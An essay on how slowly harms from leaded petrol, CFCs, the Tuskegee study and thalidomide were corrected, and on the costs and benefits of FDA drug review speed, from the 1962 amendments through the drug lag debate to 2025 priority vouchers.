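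US health officials and General Motors were alerted to the possible danger of leaded petrol before it went on sale. General Motors wanted an additive to stop its engines knocking, and its chief chemist, Thomas Midgley, chose a lead compound. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, describe how a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service about it in 1922. The head of the Service wrote to the chairman of General Motors to ask whether the company had considered public health. Midgley answered that it had given the question very serious consideration, although it had no experimental data, and sales began the next year.

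In 1924 about a dozen workers at the plants making the lead additive for petrol died, some after violent hallucinations. New York State banned leaded petrol, and in May 1925 the Surgeon General called a conference, at which several leading doctors argued that the industry should have to prove the product safe. The manufacturer stopped selling the additive while an expert committee investigated. The committee had seven months, in which it arranged a study of 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. The effects of a poison that builds up over years were unlikely to appear in that time. The committee found no good grounds for a ban, but added that longer exposure might prove harmful and that the research must continue. The Public Health Service never did that research, and for the next forty years the manufacturers paid for all the studies of the additive.

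By 1937 at least 70 per cent of American petrol contained lead. Leaded petrol had taken about fourteen years to spread that far, and the first effective limits came fifty years after its launch. Under the formula for the kettle, these figures imply that an immediate switch to leaded petrol would have added about a sixth to the total harm. The actual addition would have been smaller, because there were far fewer cars in the 1920s than in the 1960s. Acting on the warning of 1922 would have prevented almost all of the harm. The Nation (2000) estimated that about 68 million young children had toxic exposures to lead from petrol between 1927 and 1987. The limits worked quickly. Between 1976 and 1980 the amount of lead used in petrol halved, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37 per cent.

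Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which Midgley also invented, are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. For about forty years they showed no sign of doing harm. Then in 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the stratospheric ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. IGSD, an environmental policy institute, calls the world's response immediate in *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*, but governments took thirteen years to agree the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limits these gases. Until Joe Farman and his colleagues reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, it was far from certain that there would be a treaty.

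The slow spread of CFCs probably did more good than that of the other two products. Nobody understood the danger before 1974, so no regulator could have acted on it, but slow sales growth limited how much gas had collected in the air by then. If people had used CFCs in the 1930s at the 1970s rate, they might have destroyed much of the ozone layer before any chemist explained why. The thirteen years after the warning are harder to defend. Mégie (2006) argued that earlier rules would have prevented the problem or reduced it faster at a fairly modest extra cost.

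Even so, the treaty prevented an estimated 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts, according to a United Nations figure in slides from CHE (2013), an environmental health network. Farman attributed the likely escape to "good fortune rather than good judgement" in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, written after ministers had agreed in 1989 to end production completely. IGSD's *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025) describes the layer as still on its way to recovery.

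### The Tuskegee syphilis study

Unlike these three products, which spread through markets, a small government programme can do harm for decades without spreading. In 1932 the US Public Health Service began to follow about 600 Black men in Macon County, Alabama, around 400 of whom had syphilis. Its doctors wanted to observe how the disease progressed without treatment, but they told the men that they were receiving treatment for "bad blood". Penicillin was the standard cure by the late 1940s, and the staff still kept it from the men.

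Doctors at the US Public Health Service published results from the Tuskegee syphilis study in medical journals, so nobody had to discover the harm. Peter Buxtun, who interviewed patients with venereal disease for the Service in San Francisco, objected to the study in 1966 and again in 1968. In 1969 a panel of doctors considered treating the surviving men but decided to continue the study. Buxtun then took the story to a journalist. Jean Heller of the Associated Press published it in July 1972, and within four months the government announced the end of the study. In 1974 the government settled a lawsuit for $10 million, and Congress passed a law to protect the subjects of medical research.

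The Tuskegee syphilis study reached its full size soon after it began, so a faster start would have made little difference. The harm came from its length, because each year without treatment gave the disease more time to damage the men's health and spread to their wives. Even if the doctors had ended the study only when penicillin became the standard treatment, it would have been more than twenty years shorter.

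Tuskegee also weakens the hope that people will refuse to carry out a harmful policy when they can see whom it harms. A nurse, local doctors and several generations of federal officials personally kept the study going, though they knew the men, in some cases for decades. One employee who would not drop the matter eventually brought the study to an end, but only after he went outside the Service.

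### What made people act

Slowness gave people time to correct the harm in some of these histories, but someone still had to do it, and more than once it was journalists. In 1982 Yorkshire Television broadcast a two-hour documentary about Alice Jefferson, a 47-year-old woman with mesothelioma who had worked for a few months at an asbestos plant. The public anger that followed persuaded the British government to carry out recommendations that an official inquiry had made three years earlier.

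Scientific proof mattered most where people could not see the harm. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson showed that modern bodies contained far more lead than was natural. The lead industry's leading toxicologist had treated this amount as normal because he had found lead even in remote Mexican farmers. Patterson came to the subject by accident while trying to keep lead out of the samples he was using to date the Earth. After he published, he lost research contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute. The proof might have come decades earlier if the Service had paid for the studies its own committee requested in 1926, but changing the speed of car sales would not have brought it forward much.

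Liability gives a company a reason to stop causing harm before a regulator orders it to, if the claims arrive in time. By 1918, American and Canadian insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers because they expected to have to pay claims. The manufacturers felt little of that pressure, because the long delay between exposure and illness let one generation of shareholders take the profits and left the claims to a later one. Profits at Turner Brothers, the main British company, peaked in 1965, but it did not make arrangements to pay up to £1 billion in claims until 1994.

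A substitute makes a ban cheaper, but it may be available for a long time without displacing the harmful product. Some American oil refineries used mineral wool instead of asbestos in the 1940s, and asbestos cartels worked to keep such substitutes from spreading. Midgley promoted blends of petrol and alcohol as a cure for engine knock in 1921, but after his company invested in lead, he denied that any alternative existed.

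A new commercial interest helped finally drive lead out of American petrol. To meet the Clean Air Act of 1970, General Motors decided to fit its cars with catalytic converters, which use platinum to clean exhaust gases. Lead ruins the platinum, so General Motors, which had sold its share of the lead-additive business in 1962, now needed lead-free fuel. The Environmental Protection Agency still issued separate limits on health grounds, in case someone found a converter that tolerated lead, and had to defend them in court against the additive manufacturers. Leaded petrol had spread slowly half a century before, but the converters would presumably have arrived at about the same time even if every filling station in America had switched to it in 1923.

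The European Environment Agency similarly judges from its cases that a lack of political will to reduce hazards mattered even more than a lack of trusted information. This fits asbestos and Tuskegee well, but not CFCs before 1974 or mesothelioma before the late 1950s, when even officials intent on protecting the public would not have known of the hazards.

### Prevented harms and false alarms

A list of late lessons has to start with harms that happened. Hansen and Tickner note in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that in every case in the agency's first volume, early warnings existed and nobody took preventive action. The drug studies have a similar limit, because medicines that reviewers rejected or companies abandoned cannot appear among the withdrawals.

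Such lists are therefore good evidence that correction can be slow, but poor evidence of how often a long lead time makes correction unnecessary. When a toxicologist objects to a new solvent and the company drops it, the only record may be an internal memo. Thalidomide is a rare exception, because an American official delayed its approval while other countries sold it, so people could see what the delay had prevented. To measure the value of lead time, a researcher would have to start with proposals instead of disasters. She might take every product that a group of companies considered in one year and find out which they changed or abandoned, who objected, and whether the objection would have come in time under a faster procedure.

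A government that acted on every warning as good as Lucy Deane's report would sometimes restrict things that were harmless. Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that critics of regulation had described as false alarms. They accepted a case only if a regulator had taken action and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence", that the suspected risk did not exist. Four cases met both conditions: the 1976 swine flu scare in the United States, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize called Southern leaf corn blight. The harm was mainly economic, although the response to swine flu also caused some deaths and drew resources away from other health risks.

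The low rate of four false alarms in 88 cases depends heavily on how a false alarm is defined. In about a third of the cases the evidence was still uncertain or disputed, and Hansen and Tickner did not count these as false alarms. In another third, about thirty cases, the risk was real. The four false alarms therefore make up roughly one in eight of the cases that the evidence had settled. Even that is not an error rate for regulation in general, because the sample contains only decisions that somebody had already attacked, and critics may have overlooked many needless rules because they were dull.

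The definition also leaves out alarms on which no regulator acted. Hansen and Tickner therefore set aside the claim, published in 1998, that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine might cause autism. But parents who believed it left their children unprotected against measles.

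## Thalidomide in the United States and what the delay achieved

Thalidomide is a sedative that many pregnant women once took for morning sickness. West Germany began selling it in 1957, and dozens of other countries followed. Thousands of babies in these countries were born with missing or shortened limbs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not allow its sale until 1998, and then only under strict controls, as a treatment for a complication of leprosy. The birth defects in countries that sold thalidomide early give some idea of what the American delay prevented.

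### The review

The German company Chemie Grünenthal launched thalidomide on 1 October 1957, according to Drenth's *Guardian of Safety*. The historian Warsh (2018) writes that it seemed so harmless that Germans could buy it without a prescription. The William S. Merrell Company applied to the FDA on 12 September 1960 for permission to sell it in the United States as Kevadon.

A 1938 law required companies to show that a new drug was safe, but it gave the FDA only sixty days to object. If the agency missed the deadline, the application took effect and the company could start selling the drug. A reviewer who had doubts but no proof of danger could declare the application incomplete and list what it lacked. The company then had to submit more material, which started another sixty days.

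The agency gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined six weeks earlier. In a memoir that the FDA published, she recalls that her supervisors thought a sleeping pill would be an easy case for a beginner. A chemist, Lee Geismar, and a pharmacologist, Jiro Oyama, also examined the application. Geismar, who read German, found mistakes in the translated documents and gaps in the chemistry. Oyama pointed out that animals absorbed thalidomide poorly, so the large doses they survived might not show that it was safe for people. Kelsey thought that many of the thirty or so doctors' reports read more like testimonials than studies. On 10 November, the fifty-ninth day, she told Merrell by letter that the application was incomplete, as Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* recounts.

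Merrell had hoped to be selling Kevadon by Christmas, when sedatives sold best. Merrell's contact with the agency, Joseph Murray, telephoned and visited repeatedly, and in January he asked Kelsey's superiors for a different reviewer. The company contacted Kelsey and her boss fifty times, according to Kean (2024) in *The Woman Who ‘Turned Back a Plague of Old Testament Proportions’*. Her superiors left her on the case, and she continued to find Merrell's new material inadequate.

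Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a Scottish doctor, Leslie Florence. Four of his patients had taken thalidomide every night for more than a year and developed numbness or burning in their feet and hands. The journal had published the letter on 31 December, but a postal strike delayed her copy by several weeks. Murray telephoned several times in February without mentioning the letter. When Kelsey asked him about it on 23 February, he admitted he had seen it. The British distributor had warned of nerve damage on its labels since August 1960, before Merrell applied. Murray travelled to Europe and came back suggesting that poor diet might be the cause, but Kelsey asked for documents. In May she wrote to him that Merrell had apparently known about the nerve damage without openly disclosing it.

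Kelsey and her colleagues also reasoned that if a few months of thalidomide could damage an adult's nerves, up to nine months of exposure in the womb might harm a child. Doctors had recently learned that newborns cannot break down some drugs that adults tolerate, and Kelsey had seen something similar in rabbits in her earlier research. Merrell had studied thalidomide only in late pregnancy and was unwilling to do more, but offered to add a warning to the label. In September 1961 it brought its investigators to a meeting with the FDA, where they criticized the agency. When someone asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy, nobody had the data to answer, and the criticism stopped.

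The data came from Germany two months later, when the paediatrician Widukind Lenz told Grünenthal on 15 November that he suspected thalidomide of causing severe malformations. The company withdrew the drug from the German market before the end of the month. Murray passed the news to Kelsey on 30 November, fourteen and a half months after Merrell had applied. Merrell formally withdrew its application on 8 March 1962.

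### Births abroad and in the United States

Thalidomide caused birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* puts the German total at more than 2,500. The American cardiologist Helen Taussig, who investigated in Germany early in 1962, estimated that it could reach 6,000. Her figure was provisional because some women who had taken the drug had not yet given birth.

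| Where the mother obtained thalidomide | Babies with birth defects |
|---|---|
| All countries | more than 10,000 |
| West Germany | more than 2,500 |
| United States, from Merrell's samples | about 10 |
| Abroad, with the birth in the United States | 7 or more |

The two American figures come from Kelsey, who did not think they were complete. Doctors had often handed out the tablets casually and could not trace everyone who took them. Nobody knows how many miscarriages and stillbirths the drug caused.

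Merrell could distribute thalidomide before approval because the law let companies send unapproved drugs to doctors for research. It gave about 2.5 million tablets to more than 1,200 doctors, who passed them to some 20,000 patients, at least 207 of them pregnant. Much of the distribution was marketing. The company's salesmen told doctors that approval was close and that they didn't need to worry much about records, and many patients did not know the drug was experimental. Kelsey's review therefore prevented the sale of thalidomide but not its use, and she learned how widely it had spread only after Merrell withdrew the application.

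Recovering the tablets took most of a year. Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?* describes how Merrell sent a warning in December 1961 to only 37 American doctors, those named in its application. The FDA assumed these were all the doctors who had the drug. After Taussig showed Kelsey photographs and case histories from Germany in April 1962, the agency asked Merrell for a full list. In July, nearly eight months after the German withdrawal, it heard the recall was complete. *Time* magazine had named the American brand in February and the *New York Times* had reported Taussig's findings on page 37 in April, but few Americans noticed until the *Washington Post* put Kelsey on its front page on 15 July. Even one tablet can do severe damage in early pregnancy, so a warning that arrived a month late was useless to a woman at that stage.

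Comparing the American total with the German one overstates what the review achieved. Germans could buy thalidomide for four years before anyone identified the danger. If the FDA had let the sixty days run out, American sales would have begun in November 1960, only a year before the German withdrawal. They might have continued for some months after it, since Merrell sold thalidomide in Canada until the authorities there asked it to stop in March 1962. Sixteen months of American sales could still have done great damage. The United States had more than three times as many people as West Germany, and Kean reports that Merrell had 10 million tablets in its warehouses before it applied, four times as many as it gave away. The *Washington Post* wrote of "hundreds or indeed thousands" of children, and the record does not allow a much narrower estimate.

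### Why waiting revealed the danger

The FDA waited while other countries used thalidomide, and it learned that the drug caused birth defects from the harm to families there. If every country had waited as the United States did, Lenz would have had no cluster of births to investigate.

Differences between countries also helped people identify the cause. The epidemic stopped at the border with East Germany, where Grünenthal's brand was not on sale. Taussig noted that the children of American servicemen in West Germany seemed unaffected, and US army hospitals did not use thalidomide. But these comparisons were useful only to people who knew where the drug was on sale. One German investigator asked American hospitals about similar births and found few outside Cincinnati, where Merrell had its offices. He believed Americans were already buying thalidomide, so he took the low numbers as evidence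 that it was harmless. In the United States, Murray was meanwhile arguing that years of European use would have revealed any problem.

The United States might have found the danger without Germany's help if Merrell had run proper trials. Phocomelia, the malformation that thalidomide causes, normally occurs in fewer than one in 100,000 births. Among 207 ordinary pregnancies, the chance of at least one case is about one in five hundred, yet roughly ten cases resulted from Merrell's samples. One of the company's investigators had delivered deformed babies. Anyone who had kept a list of the pregnant patients and checked on their babies would probably have noticed, though only after children on that list had been harmed. Kelsey had asked for such case histories, and Merrell never supplied them.

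Economists use the term *option value of waiting* for the gain from postponing an irreversible decision until more is known. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out the idea in a 1974 paper on developing natural areas. A government that clears an old forest cannot get it back, so waiting keeps both options open. A regulator faces a similar choice if a new drug may do permanent harm.

Suppose a drug would be useful for two periods, with a benefit of 10 in each if it is safe. There is a 5 per cent chance that it is unsafe, in which case releasing it brings no benefit and causes a loss that nobody can undo. Waiting for one period reveals whether it is safe. If the loss would be 300, releasing the drug now is worth

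0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 300 = 4.

A regulator who waits gives up the first period's benefit and then releases the drug only if it is safe, which is worth

0.95 × 10 = 9.5.

Waiting is therefore better by 5.5. If the loss were only 100, releasing now would be worth 19 − 5 = 14. Waiting would still be worth 9.5, because a regulator who waits never suffers the loss. The two choices are equally good when the loss is 190.

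| | Loss of 300 | Loss of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 4 | 14 |
| Wait and learn whether the drug is safe | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 0 | 4.5 |

The last row shows that waiting without learning anything only makes the result worse. With a loss of 100, the regulator releases the drug one period late and gets 4.5 instead of 14. With a loss of 300, a release in the second period would be worth 9.5 − 15, or −5.5, so the regulator never releases the drug and gets nothing.

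With a loss of 300, waiting is the better choice only if the chance of learning the truth is above 42 per cent (4 divided by 9.5). For the United States in 1960, that chance depended largely on other countries' use of thalidomide. In the example, every country would prefer another to go first, since a country that waits can then expect 9.5, while one that releases the drug can expect 4. If no country goes first and nobody runs a trial that could detect the harm, none of them gains anything by waiting.

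The comparison clearly favoured waiting, although nobody at the FDA could have put numbers like these on thalidomide. Doctors already had other sedatives, so patients lost little by going a year without this one. Merrell's best argument was that people could not easily kill themselves with thalidomide, whereas an overdose of barbiturates, the usual sleeping pills, was often fatal. Kelsey thought there was some truth in this, but not enough to outweigh what remained unknown. For a drug that treats a fatal disease and has no substitute, the first period's benefit would be much larger, and the same wait could do more harm than good.

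### The dispute over credit

President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August 1962, and most accounts since have treated her as the person who kept thalidomide out of the country. Hooper and Henderson argued in a 2024 article in *Regulation*, the Cato Institute's magazine, that she does not deserve this reputation. They point out that the FDA had not rejected thalidomide when the German news arrived and might well have approved it later. They quote two drug researchers who thought that even the stricter rules of 1962 would not have kept it off the market, because the strain of rodent needed to reveal the defect was not in common use.

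Good evidence supports this part of their case. Taussig was also convinced that American regulators would have let thalidomide through. Kelsey admitted that her objections were "really on theoretical grounds" and that the German news surprised her. By then, Merrell had agreed to put warnings about nerve damage and pregnancy on the label. If Lenz had recognised the cause a year later, Americans might have been buying thalidomide with a pregnancy warning that could not help women who did not yet know they were pregnant.

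Hooper and Henderson also blame part of the delay on mislaid papers. Their source is Solomon Steiner, who they say was Kelsey's colleague at the drug company Lederle Laboratories after her long career at the FDA. According to Steiner, Kelsey disliked taking a position on any drug. He said she had lost some of Merrell's material and asked for more information partly to avoid admitting it.

That employment history conflicts with other accounts. According to WETA, Kelsey worked at the FDA until she was 90, while Kean writes that she retired at 98. In her memoir, Kelsey's connection with Lederle is a fellowship the company funded between 1954 and 1957, when she was doing research at a medical school in South Dakota and had not yet joined the FDA. Steiner may have heard a true story that became garbled, but the article's only evidence is his recollection.

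Even if Kelsey lost some papers, she had good reasons to hold up the application. Geismar and Oyama separately found faults in it, and Oyama worked in a different building. The chemistry was still unsettled in January 1961, Kelsey learned of the nerve damage from a medical journal, and Merrell had no study of early pregnancy to send. Kelsey was an interested party and wrote her memoir decades later. But it gives dates for letters and meetings, and Merrell's complaints at the time were about her demands for evidence, so her account is much better supported than the story of the lost papers.

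The timing of the discovery in Germany was luck, but it helped because Kelsey and her colleagues had refused to accept poor evidence for more than a year. If they had not responded, the drug would have been approved. Kelsey called the review a team effort, and her superiors also deserve some credit for not replacing her.

### The 1962 law

Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mainly about prices and marketing, and his reform bill was losing momentum. People working with him gave Kelsey's story to the *Washington Post*. Within three months Congress had unanimously passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, without Kefauver's price controls, and Kennedy signed them on 10 October 1962, as RAPS's *FDA Marks Half Century of Regulation* records.

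The amendments ended automatic approval. The FDA now had to approve a new drug before a company could sell it, even if its review took longer than 180 days. Companies also had to provide substantial evidence from well-controlled studies that the drug worked. According to an FDA history, the agency later applied this standard to drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962 and found about a third of them ineffective.

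Requiring proof of effectiveness would not have stopped thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative. But the amendments and the regulations that followed in 1963 also covered experimental drugs. Companies had to tell the FDA about a drug before testing it on people, name the doctors involved and report serious side effects. With some exceptions, doctors had to obtain their patients' consent. These rules addressed the way most of the known American victims had been exposed, through samples that the agency did not know about and could not quickly recover. Hooper and Henderson overlook these rules when they conclude that the law had almost nothing to do with the disaster that led to its passage.

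After automatic approval ended in 1962, a reviewer who overlooked a deadline kept a drug off the market, even if it was safe and patients needed it, whereas the same oversight could previously have let a dangerous drug through.

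## The drug lag and the effects of faster drug review

By the early 1970s, doctors and economists were trying to work out what American patients had lost through the 1962 amendments. They used the term *drug lag* for the time between a drug's arrival in another country and its approval in the United States. The harm from a lag is harder to see than the harm from a bad drug. Unlike the children injured by thalidomide, the patients who would have lived if a medicine had arrived two years earlier usually can't be identified, so critics of the amendments had to estimate how many there were.

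### Wardell's comparison with Britain

The pharmacologist William Wardell listed the drugs in nine fields of medicine that became available in Britain or the United States from 1962 through 1971. Wardell and Lasagna report the results in their 1975 book, *Regulation and Drug Development*. British regulators checked safety but mostly left doctors to judge how well a drug worked.

| | Britain | United States |
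|---|---|---|
| Drugs sold in both countries that arrived here first | 43 | 25 |
| Average lead for those drugs | 2.8 years | 2.4 years |
| Drugs sold only here at the end of 1971 | 77 | 21 |

Another 14 drugs reached both countries in the same year. Britain led by an average of only about nine months across all 82 shared drugs. The larger difference was in the drugs that only one country had, although the manufacturers of some of these may never have asked the FDA for approval.

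Some of the delayed drugs were important. The United States was the fifty-first country to get rifampin, one of the least toxic of the highly effective treatments for tuberculosis, which killed 6,292 Americans in 1968. It was the fifty-sixth to get cromolyn sodium, which prevents asthma attacks, and got it five and a half years after Britain.

The best-known estimate of deaths concerns nitrazepam, a sleeping pill that is much less dangerous in overdose than the barbiturates it replaced. For five years British doctors could prescribe it while American doctors had no approved sleeping pill of its type. Wardell and Lasagna calculated that at least 3,700 Americans died in that time from accidental poisoning with sedatives and sleeping pills. Because nitrazepam had taken a third of the market in New Zealand, they judged that about a third of these deaths, roughly 1,200, were preventable. In *Drug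 Lag*, the journalist Daniel Henninger later wrote that the delay may have caused all 3,700. Safety in overdose alone could not show that a sedative was safe, since Merrell had also defended thalidomide on that ground.

Wardell and Lasagna found little sign that earlier access to drugs had caused more injuries in Britain. In the hospital studies they reviewed, most serious reactions came from drugs that doctors had used for years. Britain had withdrawn two of the drugs that Americans never got, ibufenac and benziodarone, because they were toxic, but the total harm was small. The evidence of benefit was weaker, since much of it came from asking British specialists what would happen to their patients without a particular drug. Wardell and Lasagna concluded that the United States had lost more than it gained. According to Time's *The Drug Lag*, the FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, conceded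 that there was a lag, though few people at his agency supported Wardell and Lasagna's book.

### Practolol

Beta-blockers slow the heart and lower blood pressure. British doctors had several to choose from, but Americans had only propranolol. The FDA did not approve it for angina until 1973, and in 1975 had still not approved it for high blood pressure. Large American trials of the other beta-blockers had stopped for a time because the drugs were suspected of causing tumours in one strain of mouse. Critics estimated that beta-blockers could save at least 10,000 lives a year in the United States, and in 1978 Wardell gave that figure for practolol alone.

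Some British patients who took practolol for long periods developed rashes, scarred eyes or a thickening of the lining of the abdomen, and some lost their sight. The manufacturer withdrew the drug from general use in 1975. The delay in the United States protected patients there from these injuries, although the FDA had been worried about tumours and had not predicted the eye damage.

The injuries do not refute the case against the delay, because a drug that saves thousands of people a year may be worth having even if it badly harms some of them, and other beta-blockers offered similar benefits without this damage. But practolol shows that the absence of a drug from the American market did not always harm Americans. The figure of 10,000 lives also overstates the harm done by the FDA's caution. Henninger writes that beta-blockers did not reach the United States until 1976, but one of them,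 propranolol, had been on sale there since about 1968. Doctors could legally prescribe it for uses the agency had not approved, though this would have counted against them in a malpractice case.

Practolol was also a test of the policy that Wardell and Lasagna preferred. They wanted the FDA to release drugs sooner and then monitor patients more closely, because widespread harm had always come to light after a drug went on sale. Britain already had better monitoring. Eighty part-time doctors followed up selected reports of bad reactions, while the whole United States produced a quarter as many reports as Canada. Yet British patients took practolol for years before its withdrawal. Critics have argued that British regulators accepted uncertainty about safety when they let a drug onto the market, but demanded certainty before withdrawing it. Releasing drugs early under such a standard shortens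 the lead time but not the correction time.

### Peltzman's estimate of the missing drugs

Wardell mostly counted drugs that Americans got late or that were sold only abroad. The economist Sam Peltzman tried to count those that companies never developed. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), he began with new chemical entities, drugs whose active ingredient nobody has sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 of these a year in the United States from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

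To find out how much of this fall was due to the 1962 amendments, Peltzman needed to know how many drugs would have appeared without them. He assumed that the number of drugs companies want on the market depends on how large they expect the market to be. In his model, they judge its size from recent prescription numbers and spending on doctors. Each year they introduce enough new drugs to close part of the gap between the number they want and the number they already have.

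Peltzman fitted this model to the years 1948 to 1962. It accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in new drugs and implied that companies closed about two-thirds of the gap each year. He then entered the actual figures for prescriptions and doctors after 1962 to estimate how many new drugs companies would have introduced if the law had not changed. The model predicted 41 a year. Companies introduced only 16, and he attributed the shortfall of 25 to the amendments.

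Fifteen years of data is not much for a model with three explanatory variables. The number of new drugs had also already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed. The model attributes that fall to market conditions and predicts a recovery. If the cause was something else, such as a shortage of easy discoveries, the recovery might never have come even without the amendments, and Peltzman would have overstated the law's effect.

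A comparison with Britain provides a check on the model's estimate. In 1960 and 1961 the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new chemical entities as Britain, but from 1966 to 1971 it introduced only 0.52 times as many. If the ratio had stayed at its earlier level, Americans would have had about 35 new drugs a year, which is fewer than the model's 41 but more than twice the actual number. Peltzman thought the British comparison understated the effect, because British companies also sold drugs in America and might abandon one if the American trials cost too much.

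The loss of useless drugs, which would be welcome, seems to explain only part of the fall in new drugs. The FDA's later check of its older approvals found about a third ineffective, but removing a third of the predicted 41 new drugs a year would still leave 27, and the actual number was 16. Peltzman also reasoned that if the law had removed mainly trivial drugs, the remaining ones should each have sold better, but each important new drug accounted for about 0.1 per cent of prescriptions both before and after 1962.

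Peltzman estimated the cost to patients from how sales of new drugs changed as doctors gained experience with them. If advertising had fooled doctors before 1962, sales should have dropped as doctors learned the truth, and should have held up better once the FDA was checking the claims, but they held up no better. He concluded that the amendments had cost patients as much as a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on their drug purchases.

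This method works only if doctors and patients can tell from experience whether a drug is effective. They probably can with a sleeping pill, but it is much harder with a drug that lowers the chance of a heart attack ten years later, because they cannot tell whether a patient who had no heart attack would have had one without the drug. Peltzman's article also leaves the amendments' effects on safety to a longer study, so the 5 to 10 per cent figure covers only part of the law's effects.

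### The cost of delaying a COVID-19 vaccine

The value of a drug that nobody developed is hard to estimate. In *Peltzman Revisited*, the economist Casey Mulligan (2021) considered COVID-19 vaccines, whose effects and beneficiaries are known, and asked what a six-month delay in getting them would have cost the United States.

His simpler method counts only deaths. He assumes 250,000 deaths in six months and a vaccine that prevents 90 per cent of them. He values each prevented death at $2.1 million, which gives a total of $0.47 trillion. This is lower than the $9.8 million he uses for an average American because people who died of COVID-19 lost an estimated four years of healthy life, compared with nineteen for the general population.

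The other method also counts the ordinary activities that people give up to avoid infection. Mulligan puts the cost of six months without any non-essential activity at $4.3 trillion, and associates such a shutdown with a 25.4 per cent fall in private production. If the vaccine raised production by 5 per cent, a six-month delay would cost 5/25.4 of $4.3 trillion, or $0.85 trillion. If the vaccine also halved deaths, the cost of the delay would rise by $0.26 trillion to $1.11 trillion. His other combinations of assumptions give costs from $0.68 trillion to $2.05 trillion.

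The range is wide because Mulligan had to make assumptions, above all about how far a vaccine would revive the economy. The six months are also hypothetical. Moderna finalised the design of its vaccine on 13 January 2020 and first injected a volunteer on 16 March. The FDA authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later. The companies spent most of that time testing and manufacturing, so faster review alone could not have saved six months, and the FDA would have had to accept less evidence.

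Even with these reservations, the figures show that caution is expensive in a pandemic. The $1.11 trillion estimate implies that one more month of waiting would have cost about $185 billion. At $9.8 million per life, that month would have been worthwhile only if it prevented about 19,000 deaths from side effects, or one for every 13,000 of the 250 million people Mulligan assumes would be vaccinated.

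Mulligan adds that people who cannot get an approved treatment usually turn to substitutes that no regulator has tested, and he counts school closures and missed medical appointments among these. His claim that closing schools did little to prevent infection is disputable. His broader argument is sound, though, because keeping an uncertain drug off the market makes patients safer only if what they use in the meantime is no worse.

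### User fees and deadlines

A regulator has more reason to fear approving a bad drug than delaying a good one. Henninger quotes Schmidt's complaint that Congress had held more hearings to criticise approvals than he could count. AIDS patients changed that balance. In October 1988 they demonstrated at the FDA's headquarters, chanting "No more deaths!", and argued that people with a fatal illness would accept risks that others would not. The FDA had already approved the AIDS drug AZT, despite its high toxicity, within two years of the discovery that it worked. But of 46 drugs the agency approved in 1985 and 1986, 72 per cent had gone on sale abroad first, on average five and a half years earlier.

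In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Companies now pay the FDA to review their applications, and in return the agency has to meet targets for how quickly it responds. A standard review takes about ten to twelve months. The targets require only a response, which can be a refusal.

Faster approval can come from three changes, which carry different risks. Hiring more reviewers shortens the time an application spends in a queue, and patients lose no protection if the new staff examine it as carefully as existing staff would. Setting a deadline forces reviewers who still have doubts on the last day to approve the drug, refuse it or find grounds for more time. Lowering the standard of evidence lets a company skip or shorten its trials, which can save years, but some harms will then appear only after the drug is on sale.

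How much pressure a deadline creates depends on what happens when the agency misses it.

| Law | Time limit | If the FDA misses it |
|---|---|---|
| 1938, new drugs | 60 days | The company may start selling the drug |
| 1984, generic copies | 180 days | The application stays pending |
| 1992, new drugs | Agreed targets | The FDA breaks the terms on which it collects fees |

The 1984 law's limit of about six months had little effect on generic drugs, which took a median of 42 months to gain approval in 2015. Fees that Congress introduced in 2012 to pay for extra staff did not solve the problem quickly either, as the median had been 32 months that year. Approvals increased from 54 a month to 73 after May 2017, when a new commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, made competition a priority and Congress told the agency to put drugs with few competitors first. Mulligan suggests that the 1992 fees worked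 better because companies, patients and the FDA all gained from faster approval of new drugs, whereas a generic takes income from the company that held the patent. The long wait for generics was especially hard to justify because patients had already used the same active ingredients for years.

Mulligan also reports a 2008 study by Tomas Philipson and colleagues, which found that the 1992 reforms greatly benefited patients and companies with minimal loss of safety. This supports faster review, but 2008 was early to judge its safety. Drugs are often withdrawn a decade or more after launch, so some harmful ones approved under the new targets would still have been on sale. Averaging over all drugs approved since 1992 could also hide a problem with deadlines, because it combines rushed decisions with ones reviewers had enough time to make.

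The argument over drug review continued after reviews became faster. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) described critics who, after recalls such as that of the painkiller Vioxx, blamed drug-company money for unsafe medicines. It also described patient groups who still blamed the FDA for holding back new drugs.

### The priority vouchers of 2025

In June 2025 the FDA announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, a programme to cut the review of selected drugs from 10–12 months to 1–2 months. An application normally passes through several of the agency's offices. Under the new scheme, a team of specialists would read the material in advance and discuss it at a one-day meeting. The commissioner, Marty Makary, was a cancer surgeon and took the idea from the meetings where hospital doctors decide how to treat a patient.

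Part of the time saved came from counting the one to two months of review only from the final submission. Companies with vouchers had to submit manufacturing details and draft labels at least 60 days before that, and could send most of the rest before their trial had finished. The deadline was not binding, since the FDA could extend the review if the data were incomplete or ambiguous. The formal standards for safety and effectiveness stayed the same.

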